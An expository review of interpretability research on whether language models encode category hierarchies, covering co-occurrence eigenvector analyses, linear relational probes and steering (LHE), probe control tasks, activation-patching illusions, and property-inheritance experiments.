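For the contrast between plants and animals, give "plant" one positive value, "flower" and "tree" another, and the animal words the corresponding negative values. The contributions again cancel at "organism". What remains is a two-by-two matrix that mixes the contrast in the middle level (plant − animal, divided by √2) with the one in the bottom level (flower + tree − bird − fish, divided by 2). Its entries are 1.80 and 2.11 on the diagonal and 0.74 off it, so its eigenvalues are

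1.95 ± 0.76 = 2.71 and 1.20.

The other three eigenvectors give the same value to all words on a level.

| Eigenvalue | Pattern over the seven words |
|---|---|
| 3.47 | all positive, about 0.5 for organism, plant and animal and 0.3 for the rest |
| 2.71 | plant, flower and tree against animal, bird and fish |
| 1.80 | flower against tree |
| 1.80 | bird against fish |
| 1.73 | a contrast between levels |
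| 1.20 | plant, bird and fish against animal, flower and tree |
| 1.06 | another contrast between levels |

If the seven words were unrelated, all seven eigenvalues would be 1.97. The eigenvalue for the plant-animal contrast is higher because the three words on each side are similar to one another, and the eigenvalue for the flower-tree contrast is lower because the two words being contrasted are slightly similar. With only two coordinates, the vectors would separate plants from animals but give "flower" and "tree" the same position.

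This order holds in general by the theorem. For each subtree, the strongest contrast between its two halves has an eigenvalue at least as large as the corresponding one for any smaller subtree. This is because the matrix for a small subtree is a corner of the matrix for a larger one, and enlarging a symmetric matrix can't lower its largest eigenvalue. Adding a fourth level to the organism tree would give eigenvalues of about 3.4 for the top split, 2.7 for the splits below it and 1.8 for those at the bottom. The result extends to any fixed number of branches at each split. WordNet's branching is irregular, so the theorem is only an approximation for most of its trees.

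### Tests on sampled subtrees

Nava and Wyart chose the organism tree for illustration. In their main test, they sample up to 5,000 regular trees of 15 words under each of the 21 categories with enough descendants. For each tree, they calculate the inner products between the 15 word vectors and compare the leading eigenvectors of the resulting matrix with the predicted ones.

Comparing them one by one would be unreliable. Eigenvalues such as 1.80, 1.80 and 1.73 are so close that small fluctuations blend their patterns. The test therefore asks how much the spaces spanned by the k leading eigenvectors overlap:

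g(k) = (1/k) ‖U_kᵀ V_k‖²,

where U_k holds the observed eigenvectors, V_k holds the predicted ones, and the double bars with the square mean the sum of all squared entries. The overlap is 1 if the two spaces coincide and averages k/15 for a random space.

The vectors calculated from Wikipedia and Gemma's output vectors both overlapped with the prediction much more than vectors reassigned at random across the vocabulary. Both also exceeded a stricter control that shuffles each sampled tree's vectors among its 15 positions, so the overlap can't be explained just by the words being related. With seven-word trees, the number of usable categories rose to 144, and most still exceeded the stricter control. Replacing the exponential function with a power law made little difference.

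However, the theorem only requires similarity to fall with distance in the tree, and the same coarse-to-fine splits follow whatever causes the fall. The prediction's success in Gemma shows that the similarities between its output vectors have this property. Co-occurrence is a plausible cause because it produces the property by itself. Establishing that co-occurrence is the cause in Gemma would require training language models on texts with altered co-occurrence and checking whether the geometry changes accordingly.

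### Right angles from a distance function

Nava and Wyart also built vectors from f(d) itself and repeated Park and colleagues' test of the angle between a parent's vector and the child-minus-parent difference. The cosines again clustered near zero, even though Nava and Wyart chose 70% of the words separately for each category. Substituting a wrong parent moved the cosines away from zero, but this also happens with arbitrary categories.

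Their result on held-out words is more informative. In the vectors built from f(d), as in Gemma, words left out of the fitting lie further along their category's direction than random words do. The seven-word tree shows why. Suppose the vector for "animal" is the average of the word vectors for "animal" and "bird", leaving out "fish". The score of "fish" is then

[½ f(1) + ½ f(2)] / [½ f(0) + ½ f(1)] = exp(−1.235) = 0.29,

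while "flower" scores 0.02. (This is also not in the paper.) A category of two fitted words is too small for a score near 1, because each word's similarity to itself makes up most of the denominator. But "fish" already scores well above "flower", whereas the left-out member of the meaningless category "blegg" scored 0, the same as the non-members. Similarity that falls with distance can therefore account for the part of Park and colleagues' evidence that arbitrary categories could not reproduce.

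Nava and Wyart describe these vectors as coming from a purely co-occurrence-driven model, which somewhat overstates the role of co-occurrence. The vectors take every distance from WordNet and only the rate of decay from Wikipedia, so the tree is built in. Nava and Wyart report the angle test for these idealised vectors and for Gemma, but not for the vectors calculated from the actual counts, where individual pairs scatter around the average. The idealised vectors also gave more variable results than Gemma's.

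### Months that never appear together

Karkada and colleagues show that word vectors built from co-occurrence contain more than a record of which words appear together, which would resemble the separate stored links of the memorisation account. They studied words with a place in time or space, such as months, years and US states. How often two months co-occur depends mainly on how far apart they are in the year, with December counted as next to January. They prove that the leading eigenvectors of a co-occurrence matrix with this pattern are sine and cosine waves, which place the months on a circle in calendar order. The circle appears in word vectors from Wikipedia and in the hidden states of Gemma 2 2B, a later Google model.

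The researchers then set the co-occurrence of every pair of months to the chance level, which removed any direct information about which months go together. Word vectors built from the altered data, with 1,000 coordinates and a vocabulary of 25,000 words, still put the months in the right order around a circle. The order can survive because many other words are seasonal, such as "ski", which occurs more often near "December" than near "August", and "beach", which does the reverse. Adding just ten strongly seasonal words restored the order, but adding number words, which have no season, did not.

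The same could happen with categories, so that robins and sparrows get similar vectors even if no sentence mentions both birds. Compressing the counts fills in a relation that the text never states directly. A model that learned this way would have something more useful than isolated links, but its vectors would still come only from word statistics.

### Hidden states depart further from word statistics

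*World Properties without World Models* (Barenholtz, 2026) uses fixed word vectors as a control for claims about what language models represent. Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark had fitted linear probes to the hidden states of Meta's Llama-2 models to predict where places are and when historical figures lived. Barenholtz fitted the same kind of probe to averages of fixed word vectors instead. These probes explained 50 to 59% of the variance in the coordinates of held-out places, compared with roughly 90% for the Llama-2 probes.

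Much of the difference came from putting places in the right country. Within a country, all the representations ordered places poorly. Vectors tied to individual Wikipedia articles, which distinguish places that share a name, predicted coordinates as well as Pythia-2.8B, a smaller language model. Barenholtz concludes that successful decoding alone can't distinguish a representation of location from word associations. The control doesn't cover interventions or tests of behaviour, so he leaves open what those might show.

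*From Associations to Activations* (Schiekiera, Zimmer and colleagues, 2026) compared the hidden states of eight language models with the models' word associations. Each model did two tasks with 5,000 common nouns. In one, it saw a noun with 16 candidate words and picked the two most related to it. In the other, it produced five associations of its own for each noun. The researchers used the answers to calculate how similar each pair of nouns was, then correlated this with the similarity of the nouns' hidden states. The table gives the correlations averaged over models, layers and ways of prompting.

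| Source of the similarities | Correlation with hidden states |
|---|---|
| Hidden states of the other seven models | 0.74 |
| Choosing among 16 candidates | 0.43 |
| FastText, a set of fixed word vectors | 0.20 |
| Free association | 0.18 |

A correlation of 0.20 means that FastText accounts for only about 4% of the variation in hidden-state similarity, which is surprisingly little if word co-occurrence determines a model's geometry. The figure probably understates the connection, because FastText and the language models learned from different texts and most pairs of nouns are barely related. The language models may agree strongly with each other because of statistics in their shared training text that involve more than pairs of nearby words. The result is therefore evidence that co-occurrence counts don't fully explain hidden states, but not that text statistics in general can't.

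Schiekiera and colleagues attribute the table's weaker result for free association to noisy estimates. Free association spreads the answers over an open vocabulary, so two nouns share few responses. The result could also be read as evidence that hidden states reflect considered judgments of relatedness more than loose association. Schiekiera and colleagues also note that their analysis is correlational, since they did not change any hidden states to see whether the choices changed.

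Nava and Wyart found a similar gap between output vectors and hidden states. When they repeated their test on the middle layers of Gemma and a Llama model, the overlap with the predicted splits was much weaker, though still above the controls. They gave the models only single words, such as "Animal", so they may have missed structure that appears only in sentences. Karkada and colleagues found a case where context helps. "May" is both a month and a verb, and its fixed vector mixes the two uses. In a prompt that makes it clear the month is meant, the hidden states for the months become more circular from layer to layer. The co-occurrence theory doesn't explain this, because it gives each word one vector.

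The mathematics applies to word2vec and doesn't describe how current language models learn. Nava and Wyart call the training of transformers, the design behind those models, an open problem. *Geometry of Semantics in Next-Token Prediction* (2025) partly addresses it with an analysis of next-token prediction in which concepts emerge as principal components of the training data's statistics.

*Learning to Read Out* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) describes how each training step pulls the output vector of the correct next token towards the current hidden state and pushes the others away. Words that follow similar contexts therefore tend to get similar output vectors, much as in word2vec. In the Pythia models, WordNet categories became readable from the output vectors within about the first 1% of training. But at an early stage, the hidden state after "The keys to the cabinet" already contained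 the information that the subject is plural, while the output vectors still favoured "is" over "are". Studying only the output vectors can therefore miss information already present in the hidden states.

### Statistical origin and use

Park and colleagues derived the right angles from what adding a concept vector should do to a model's predictions, but Nava and Wyart get much the same pattern from vectors that nobody designed or trained for that purpose. Finding the pattern in a language model is therefore no evidence that the model has machinery for handling hierarchies. Nava and Wyart conclude that the organisation may be useful for function but does not arise because of it.

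The claim about what drives this geometry goes further than the evidence. Training adjusts a language model's output vectors to improve its predictions, and knowing which words occur together helps predict words. In that sense, co-occurrence statistics affect the vectors because they serve a function, prediction, even if that function has nothing specifically to do with hierarchy. The experiments support the narrower conclusion that the geometry can be explained without a special mechanism for hierarchy.

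The origin of a structure also does not settle whether a model uses it. Karkada and colleagues trace the circle of months to co-occurrence, but they also cite evidence that language models use circular structure for addition that wraps around, such as finding the month five months after November. Later layers could likewise come to rely on a tree-like arrangement that began as a by-product of word statistics. Rumelhart's network, for example, used similarities learned from its training examples to predict that the new sparrow had wings and feathers.

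People write "bird" near "animal" partly because birds are animals, so a model that absorbs co-occurrence counts also absorbs some information about the world. But people also write "dog" near "leash", and the counts don't record which kind of relation links each pair. The counts are also symmetric (M_ij = M_ji), so the entry for "bird" and "animal" is the same in either order. Inheritance runs only one way, since every bird has what all animals have, but an animal need not have wings. The eigenvectors that contrast levels could help a model tell broad words from narrow ones, but the geometry doesn't show whether the model applies that distinction when it learns a new fact about birds.

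## Linear maps from cities, people and companies to their categories

Co-occurrence counts are the same in both directions, but the linear maps in Sakata and colleagues' method, Linear Hierarchical Encoding (LHE), go only from a child to its parent. The maps take hidden states as input, so they can handle names of several tokens, which the WordNet tests on output vectors could not. Most of LHE's techniques come from two earlier papers on relations between a subject and an object, such as a musician and an instrument.

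### Approximating a model by its own derivative

When a model completes "Miles Davis plays the", it turns the hidden state for the subject, s, into a later hidden state, o, from which it predicts "trumpet". Many layers lie between the two, so the function F that leads from s to o is complicated. Hernandez, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, approximated it by

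o ≈ Ws + b.

Hernandez and colleagues calculated W from the model itself, as the Jacobian of F, whereas a probe would learn W from labelled examples. The Jacobian is a table of derivatives. The entry in row i and column j is the rate at which the i-th number of o changes when the j-th number of s changes slightly.

If s were a single number instead of a vector, F might be s². At s = 3 its slope is 6, and the tangent line is 6s − 9. For s = 3.1 the line gives 9.6, close to the true 9.61, but for s = 5 it gives 21 instead of 25. A Jacobian is also only a local approximation and usually has to be recomputed for every input, as *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models* (2025) explains. Hernandez and colleagues averaged it over a few subjects and tested whether the average also works for new ones. Success varies a lot between relations. The approximation works for over 80% of countries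 and their largest cities but for less than 30% of stars and their constellations, according to *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (Merullo, Smith and colleagues, 2025).

Chanin, Hunter and Camburu (2023), in *Identifying Linear Relational Concepts in Large Language Models*, turned these maps into concept vectors by inverting them, so that they run from the object to the subject. They averaged over all the object's tokens, because names like "Bill Gates" and "Bill of Rights" start with the same token. They also took the object's hidden state from a layer before the last.

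Sakata and colleagues added a separate map for each depth and domain, so the step from cities to countries has a different map from the step from countries to regions. In Llama 3.1 8B, s is the hidden state of the last token of the child's name at layer 12, and o is the average hidden state of the parent's tokens at layer 21. Each W has 4,096 rows and columns, or nearly 17 million entries, and is an average over eight examples. Fitting W to eight pairs of vectors would have left nearly all of these entries arbitrary, but the derivatives determine every entry without any fitting.

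### From the map to concept vectors

Sakata and colleagues find a direction for "part of Japan" among the hidden states of cities by applying the inverse of the city-to-country map to the hidden states for "Japan". An exact inverse would cause problems because the map's matrix W responds strongly to some directions in a city's hidden state s and hardly at all to others.

Suppose that W doubles the first of two numbers and multiplies the second by 0.01. If o − b for some country is (1, 0.05), the exact inverse divides the first number by 2 and the second by 0.01, which gives (0.5, 5). This result points almost entirely along the direction that W shrinks to nearly zero. A low-rank inverse, written W†, keeps only the directions that W scales by the largest factors and sets the rest to zero, which here gives (0.5, 0). The rank is the number of directions kept.

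The concept vector for a parent c is the average

W†(o − b)

over the examples whose parent is c, rescaled to length one. To read the parent of a new child with hidden state a, the researchers choose the c with the largest inner product v_c · a. They call the share of correct choices accuracy.

For steering, they change the hidden state h of the child's last token at every layer:

h ← h + β |h| (v_new − v_old).

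Here |h| is the length of h, and β sets the strength of the edit. Chanin and colleagues explain that editing one layer isn't enough because the model could still use the unedited states from the layers below. They found that β = 0.075 works well for Llama2-7b. If the two concept vectors are perpendicular, their difference has length √2, so this edit is about 11% as long as the hidden state.

### Results on unseen branches

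The five domains are places, research topics, people, organisations and organisms. The place hierarchy is by far the largest, with about 28,000 cities and other places at the bottom level, compared with 224 people. Sakata and colleagues generated candidate people and organisations with GPT-5 and kept those that exist in Wikidata, a public database of facts. They tested two Llama models, with 3 and 8 billion weights, and two Qwen3 models from Alibaba, with 8 and 14 billion.

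In every domain, training and testing used different main branches of the tree. Chanin and colleagues had used an easier division, in which every object in the test also had at least one subject in the training half. Even under the stricter division, the concept vector for Japan requires hidden states for the name "Japan", so the category names are given and only the relation between the names is new in the test.

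Sakata and colleagues compared LHE with two baselines. The first, input averaging, uses the average hidden state of a parent's children as the parent's concept vector. The second is a support vector machine (SVM), a standard linear classifier. An SVM can't predict a category it has never seen, so they gave it some examples from the test branches, which is an advantage over LHE. The table gives results for Llama 3.1 8B, averaged over the levels of each tree.

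| Domain | Accuracy, LHE | SVM | Averaging | Steering success, LHE | SVM | Averaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Places | 0.68 | 0.55 | 0.41 | 0.67 | 0.58 | 0.42 |
| Research topics | 0.52 | 0.36 | 0.29 | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| People | 0.89 | 0.63 | 0.47 | 0.65 | 0.32 | 0.10 |
| Organisations | 0.93 | 0.72 | 0.35 | 0.57 | 0.35 | 0.07 |
| Organisms | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.44 | 0.57 | 0.28 | 0.18 |

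LHE does best on both measures in every domain. The averages are hard to compare with chance because they combine choices among a few continents with choices among dozens of countries. They may also be somewhat optimistic, since the researchers chose the layers and rank that gave the best average of accuracy and steering success. Still, three settings per model leave little room for overfitting, and the accuracy on unseen branches is good evidence that the child's hidden state linearly encodes information about the parent.

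Both scores were highest when W† kept about 150 to 250 of 3,000 to 5,000 directions. Sakata and colleagues conclude that a relatively small part of the space holds the hierarchical information. But this range is for a single map, and the maps for different domains use largely different directions, so the model as a whole may use many more.

### What counts as successful steering

An intervention counts as a success if the target parent becomes more probable than the original one, even if the target isn't the model's top answer. Suppose a model completes "Paris is part of" with "France" at 90% and "Germany" at 1%. An edit would succeed if it lowered "France" to 1%, raised "Germany" to 2% and left most of the remaining probability on "Europe". Because the formula subtracts the vector for the old parent, part of the score may come from suppressing "France". A stricter test would count how often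 the target becomes the most probable answer.

Some edits changed the answer outright. After steering, Llama 3.1 8B placed the Indian town of Silvassa in Japan and called the baseball player Hank Aaron a soccer player, but it still called LeBron James a basketball player after an edit towards tennis. These cases don't test whether the model would then expect people in Silvassa to speak Japanese.

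The comparison with input averaging is also less clear than it looks in the table. The concept vectors have length one, but the edit depends on the difference between two of them. Averages of hidden states are probably similar across categories. If two of them have a cosine of 0.9, their difference has length √(2 − 1.8) ≈ 0.45, less than a third of the √2 for perpendicular vectors. With the same β, input averaging would then make a much smaller edit, and its low scores could be due to the size of the edit as well as its direction.

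### The weak results for Qwen3 14B and for research topics

Steering was least reliable in the largest model and for research topics. On the examples that all four models had answered correctly, it succeeded for only 12% to 19% of research topics, depending on the model. In Qwen3 14B it also succeeded for only 12% of organisms, although accuracy on them was 80%. Sakata and colleagues suggest that this model may not linearly encode the representations that influence its predictions.

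The results in the paper's appendix make this less likely. The main experiments used a multiple-choice prompt that listed the possible parents and asked the model to pick one. The appendix reports the same experiments with unfinished sentences such as "Osaka is part of", preceded by five examples of the same form. The table gives the steering success for Qwen3 14B with both prompts, in each case on the examples the model had answered correctly.

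| Domain | Multiple choice, LHE | Averaging | Plain sentence, LHE | Averaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Places | 0.53 | 0.55 | 0.71 | 0.79 |
| Research topics | 0.24 | 0.17 | 0.38 | 0.28 |
| People | 0.28 | 0.19 | 0.78 | 0.68 |
| Organisations | 0.58 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.55 |
| Organisms | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.47 | 0.54 |

With plain sentences, Qwen3 14B's success rises in every domain and nearly triples for people. Llama 3.1 8B also improves, to between 0.57 and 0.92. The low figures for Qwen3 14B therefore depend heavily on the prompt and can't support a general claim about how the model encodes hierarchies.

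In Qwen3 14B, plain averages of the children's hidden states also steer the model better than LHE does for places and organisms. Moving a city's hidden state towards the average for another country's cities is therefore enough to steer the model, as the similarity account predicts.

A low LHE score may also result from errors in the Jacobian approximation. In *Relational Linear Properties in Language Models*, Valer, Gresele and colleagues (2026) call Jacobian approximations crude and instead train a linear probe to reproduce the model's answer probabilities. The probe found linear structure that the Jacobian method missed, though the results varied with the model, the layer and sometimes the wording of the question. Trying such a probe on Qwen3 14B would be useful before concluding that the information isn't linear.

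### Only facts the model already answers correctly

Before the experiments, Sakata and colleagues removed every parent-child pair that the model got wrong in the multiple-choice test. For Llama 3.1 8B, this left about 90% of the places at the bottom level but only 44% of the research topics. The filter makes sense for their purpose, because they can't extract knowledge that the model lacks. But the test had five options, so a pair the model only guessed at would still pass a fifth of the time.

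The filter removes the pairs that would reveal most about whether a model reasons over structured knowledge. A model that relied on similarity might call a whale a fish, for example, and the filter would drop the whale. Among the facts that remain, a correct answer could come from a stored link, from similarity or from an inference through the tree, and LHE's accuracy is the same in all three cases.

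Linear maps tend to work better for relations whose subjects and objects often appear together in the training text. Merullo and colleagues studied 25 relations, such as the one between a country and its capital, in the OLMo models, whose training data are public. They counted how often the subject and object of each fact appear in the same stretch of training text, and tested the maps of Hernandez and colleagues at eight points during training. Success at steering the model with these maps had a correlation of 0.82 with how often subject and object appear together, compared with 0.66 for the subject alone and 0.59 for the object alone. In the 7-billion-weight model, the maps worked almost perfectly once a relation's pairs had appeared together at least about 1,000 times on average, however early in training this happened.

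We would expect this if the maps pick up memorised associations. But a model can only learn a city's country from text that connects the two, so organised knowledge would also depend on frequency to some extent. The averages cover whole relations, so they can't show what happens for a rarely mentioned town. If a map could find a town's country even though the training text never mentions the two together, memorised associations would not explain the result.

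### Levels that contradict each other

LHE decodes each level separately, so its outputs at different levels may not fit into a single tree. For "dolphin", the lower-level map correctly gives Cetacea, the group of whales and dolphins, but the map at the next level gives fish. For the Chinese town of Leping, LHE gives India as the country and Eastern Asia as the region, but in the classification used here Eastern Asia includes China and not India.

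These errors are in the readout, not in the model's answers. The examples come from the filtered data, so the model had chosen the right parent when asked. The model had enough information to answer correctly, but the linear map failed to recover it.

The contradictions matter because the accuracy scores measure each link separately. If the hidden states held a path through a tree, the country would determine the region, but LHE neither requires the levels to agree nor checks that they do. A model with three unconnected links for Leping could score just as well. Sakata and colleagues give only selected examples, so we don't know how often the levels agree. The share of children whose whole chain is consistent, even if it is wrong, would be a better test for a tree than the accuracy of single links.

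### What transfers between domains

When Sakata and colleagues used maps from another domain, the maps often still found the right parents but mostly failed at steering, almost completely in some pairs of domains. This may be because a borrowed map partly copies its input. The concept vector for Japan would then resemble the hidden state for the word "Japan", and "Osaka" may be closer to "Japan" than to "Brazil" just because the two words are related. That would be enough to choose the right parent. But later layers may read a city's country from quite different directions, in which case adding the vector would have little effect.

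Christ, Csiszárik and colleagues (2025) found some support for this in *The Structure of Relation Decoding Linear Operators in Large Language Models*. In three models, including Llama 3.1 8B, they applied linear maps for one relation to the subjects of every other relation. One group of maps behaved much like copies. They worked on each other's subjects even though their relations, such as which company makes a chip and which mathematician a theorem is named after, had nothing else in common.

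Most of the other exchanges worked between relations with a common property. A map for the typical gender of an occupation worked about as well for university degrees, and maps for the country of a landmark and the language of a country were also partly interchangeable. Christ and colleagues conclude that the maps extract coarse properties, such as "the country that goes with X", and don't represent particular relations. They trained their maps to predict the object, so the result may not carry over exactly to maps made by averaging Jacobians.

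The hierarchical reading of LHE is weaker if the "part of Japan" vector stands for a general association with Japan. "Part of Japan" is a link in a tree, but "goes with Japan" also fits sushi, the yen and Toyota. A direct test would apply the city-to-country map to Japanese foods and companies. If their inner products with the vector were as high as those of Japanese cities, the vector would stand for an association with Japan.

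### Similar shapes across domains

Sakata and colleagues report that the concept vectors of different domains form similar shapes, although the domains use different directions. To summarise a shape, they grow a ball around each vector and record the radii at which the overlapping balls merge clusters or form loops. These summaries can be compared without matching the items of one domain with those of another. The average distance between the summaries of two hierarchical domains was 1.88, compared with 4.87 between a hierarchical domain and nouns from ordinary text, such as film reviews and programming questions.

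In this comparison, the points for the hierarchical domains are concept vectors that the researchers had passed through W†, averaged and rescaled to length one, but the points for the nouns are hidden states taken directly from the model. Two sets of vectors processed the same way may resemble each other more than either resembles unprocessed ones, regardless of any hierarchy. Golechha and colleagues' objection to the right angles suggests a better control: sending categories of unrelated words through the same procedure to see whether they give the same shape. The summary also ignores labels, so it can't show that Asia lies above Japan.

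### An older warning about typical category words

Doubts about reading "is a" relations from vectors predate present-day language models. Researchers used to train classifiers on pairs of fixed word vectors, x and y, to decide whether x is a kind of y. In 2015 Omer Levy and colleagues showed that these classifiers mostly learned whether y is a typical category word, such as "animal" or "fruit", and made little use of x.

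For a linear classifier that receives the two vectors side by side, simple algebra explains the problem. Its score is

p · x + q · y + r,

where p and q are learned weights and r is a constant. The pairs (cat, animal) and (banana, fruit) together have the same total score as the exchanged pairs (cat, fruit) and (banana, animal), because both totals contain the same four words. If the classifier accepts both true pairs by giving them positive scores, it must also accept at least one of the false ones.

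LHE largely avoids this bias. Its score v_c · a multiplies a vector for the parent by a vector for the child, so the highest-scoring parent can change with the child. A weaker form of the bias is still possible, because the hidden states of cities share a common component, and a country whose concept vector points along it scores higher with every city. Comparing how often LHE predicts each country with the true counts would show whether this happens.

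### Control tasks

Another warning concerns what a probe can learn by itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, compared probes to craftspeople, whose results depend on their skill as well as their materials. They gave each word a random label and trained the probe on these labels too. Random labels have no basis in the model, so any success on them has to come from the probe. The difference between the two accuracies is called selectivity:

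selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on interpreting models, still presents this as a baseline for probes. *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021) applied the idea to geography by shuffling the labels in a test of which countries share a border.

*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions an assumption behind this method, that success on random labels is due to the probe alone. In its experiments, a probe that uses the language model itself scored 74% on random word classes, only about 20 points below its score on the real ones. By Hewitt and Liang's measure, it was the least selective probe in the comparison, though another test suggested the opposite.

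A control task with random labels would probably not undermine the LHE results. LHE computes W from derivatives, without a training step that could memorise a random label such as Peru for Osaka. The test branches also share no children with the training branches, and no method can predict random labels for unseen items. The SVM could more easily have memorised labels, because it is trained on them and was exposed to some of the test data.

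Random labels do not rule out shortcuts that are present in the hidden states, such as spelling or general similarity. More recent controls test for a particular shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes on hidden states from different steps of a model's written reasoning. To check whether a probe only recognises the step, the paper gives all hidden states from the same step one random label. A similar control for hierarchies could group cities by the language their names seem to come from, or by words that often appear near them, and test how much of the accuracy remains within each group.

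### Misleading interventions

Steering can also mislead about whether a model uses a direction. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed this for interventions that replace part of one hidden state with the same part of another.

Take hidden states with two numbers. The first is 1 for French cities and −1 for German ones, but no later layer uses it. The second is 0 for every city, but later layers would make "France" more probable if it were positive. Paris is then (1, 0) and Berlin is (−1, 0). Replacing Berlin's whole state with that of Paris does not affect the output. Now replace only the part along the direction (1, 1)/√2. The two states differ by √2 along this direction, so Berlin becomes

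(−1, 0) + √2 × (1, 1)/√2 = (0, 1).

The second number is now 1, and "France" becomes more probable. The direction separates French from German cities and changes the answer as predicted, but the model never uses it to tell the cities apart. Makelov and colleagues searched for directions with a large effect on the output and found one like this in a component that contributes almost nothing to the task.

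Wu and colleagues disputed this interpretation in 2024. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) gave a more general account in *Whose Effect Is It?*. They prove that if a hidden state is split into perpendicular parts, the effects of replacing each part add up to approximately the effect of replacing the whole state. In the example, the other part lies along (1, −1)/√2. Replacing it turns Berlin into (0, −1), which lowers "France" by as much as the first replacement raised it, so replacing the whole state has no effect.

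Part of a state can therefore have a larger effect than the whole state only if the rest has an opposing effect. Training that rewards large effects tends to select such parts. In one published case, a single direction for positive and negative sentiment reached 109.8% of the effect of the whole state. When Tanyel and Ayvaz changed only the training goal, to matching the effect of the whole state, most of the excess disappeared. They also found excess effects in the hidden states passed from layer to layer, which Makelov and colleagues had argued are less prone to the illusion than the inside of a component.

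LHE avoids much of this problem. Apart from the choice of layers and rank, it doesn't train its vectors to have a large effect, and W† can only produce directions that W responds to. In the example, the derivative with respect to the first number is zero, so that unused number can't enter a concept vector. The vectors would lie along the second number, which is 0 for every city, so the readout would be no better than guessing. The high accuracy on real models is therefore evidence against concept vectors of that kind.

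The accuracy and the steering could still have different causes, because a concept vector could combine two directions. Hidden states may differ between countries along one direction that has only a weak effect on the answer, which would explain the accuracy. Another direction may have a strong effect on the answer even though hidden states don't normally differ along it, which would explain the steering. Steering also changes a hidden state by a chosen amount, which may take it beyond the values it has for any real city.

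It would help to make the comparison that Tanyel and Ayvaz recommend, replacing the whole hidden state for "Paris" with the one for "Berlin" in the same layers and measuring how far the answer moves towards "Germany". Sakata and colleagues compared LHE only with other ways of choosing a direction. If their concept vectors moved the answer further than replacing the whole state does, the excess would not be evidence that the model stores the country along those directions.

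## Whether models extend properties from a category to its members

Successful steering does not show whether a model extends a category's properties to its members. This kind of inheritance is a harder test than naming a category, because the model has to use the category without being asked for it. To conclude from "birds have the T9 hormone" that robins have it, the model has to supply the fact that robins are birds.

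"Birds fly" is true although penguins don't, so a general statement about birds supports a conclusion about robins less firmly than a statement about all birds does. In 2002 Gelman and colleagues found that adults, and children from the age of four, extended a new property to a particular bear most readily after hearing that all bears have it, less readily after "bears have it", and least readily after "some bears have it". Padmanabhan, Song and Misra (2026), in *Bears, all bears, and some bears*, repeated the experiment with models that accept both pictures and text. Two of the ten models they tried reliably recognised the animals and understood "all" and "some", and both followed the human order. These two models are therefore sensitive to whether a statement is about all bears, bears in general or some bears, though the experiment doesn't show whether they would exempt a known exception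 such as the penguin.

People hesitate to extend a category's properties even to members they don't regard as exceptions. Steven Sloman reported in 1998 that people extend a new property of birds more willingly to robins than to penguins, although they agree that both are birds. He concluded that people may judge how similar two categories are instead of consulting a stored tree of categories.

### Daxable shovels and spears

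Rodriguez, Mueller and Misra (2024), in *Characterizing the Role of Similarity in the Property Inferences of Language Models*, asked which of the two explanations fits language models. To rule out memorised answers, they used an invented property in prompts of the form "Given that dogs are daxable, is it true that corgis are daxable?" They tested four models trained to follow instructions: Gemma 2 with 2 and 9 billion weights, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B. For each prompt they calculated

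P(Yes) / [P(Yes) + P(No)],

and counted the answer as Yes if this was above 0.5.

The researchers used 2,016 true pairs of a category and a member, drawn from 44 categories such as birds, tools and desserts. For each category they added an equal number of non-members, half the most similar to the category and half the least similar. They measured similarity with two kinds of vectors. One kind was computed from text, with a separate vector for each sense of a word. The other was fitted to people's choices of the odd one out among three objects. The table gives examples for the category "garden tool", with similarities based on people's choices and answers from the larger Gemma model.

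| Item | Garden tool? | Similarity to "garden tool" | Relative probability of Yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| shovel | yes | 0.83 | 0.99 |
| hose | yes | 0.72 | 0.76 |
| spear | no | 0.81 | 0.55 |
| ham | no | 0.13 | 0.01 |

The hose gets a higher value than the spear despite being less similar, so this kind of similarity can't fully explain the values. But a model that used only membership would treat the shovel and the hose alike, and it would not be uncertain about spears.

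Over all pairs, the answers matched category membership 79% to 85% of the time when the non-members were chosen by people's judgments, and 84% to 90% when they were chosen from text. A model that relied on similarity alone, answering Yes for the more similar half of the items in each category, would be right only about 66% of the time if similarity were measured by people's judgments and 53% if it were measured from text. These two figures are not in the paper but follow from the make-up of its held-out data. The answers also depended on the property. When the premise used "are daxable" and the question used "have feps", the models answered No in 83% to 98% of cases.

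Rodriguez and colleagues also report rank correlations between the models' answers and similarity, of 0.59 to 0.68 when similarity is measured by people's judgments and 0.26 to 0.42 when it is measured by the text vectors. These correlations are weak evidence that similarity matters, because members tend to be more similar to their category than non-members are. If every member were more similar than every non-member, a model that used only membership would show a correlation of 0.87. Stronger evidence is that, among the true members, the models on average gave higher values to the more similar ones.

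Inheritance runs only downwards in a tree, so the researchers also swapped the nouns and asked, for example, whether dogs are daxable given that corgis are. Among the true pairs, the smaller Gemma model switched from Yes to No only 24% of the time and the larger one 49%, with the other two models in between. A Yes to the swapped question isn't necessarily a mistake, since people also guess that what is true of robins is true of birds. But a model that answers Yes in both directions may be relying on a symmetric relation between the nouns, such as similarity or co-occurrence. The results also depend heavily on wording, as a different prompt raised the smaller Gemma's figure from 24% to 55%.

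### Swapping the judgment that B is a kind of A

Rodriguez and colleagues then looked for the part of the hidden state that encodes the judgment "B is a kind of A". The judgment may be spread across several coordinates. If it depends on the sum of two, for example, rotating the axes by 45 degrees turns that sum into one coordinate, which a researcher can change without changing the others. Their method, distributed alignment search, learns a suitable rotation from examples.

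Suppose one prompt asks about birds and orchids, and another asks about birds and robins. The researchers copy the selected part of the hidden state from the robin prompt into the orchid prompt. If that part encodes the model's judgment of whether the item belongs to the category, the answer for orchids should change from No to Yes. They trained the rotation on 3,000 prompts and tested it on 1,018 others.

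Swaps worked best at the last token of the second noun, in the middle layers. They had little effect at the first noun, as expected in a model that processes text from left to right, because at "birds" it has not yet processed "robins". As a control, the researchers trained the method to produce the irrelevant words "chart" and "view" instead of Yes and No, and it always succeeded less often with these words.

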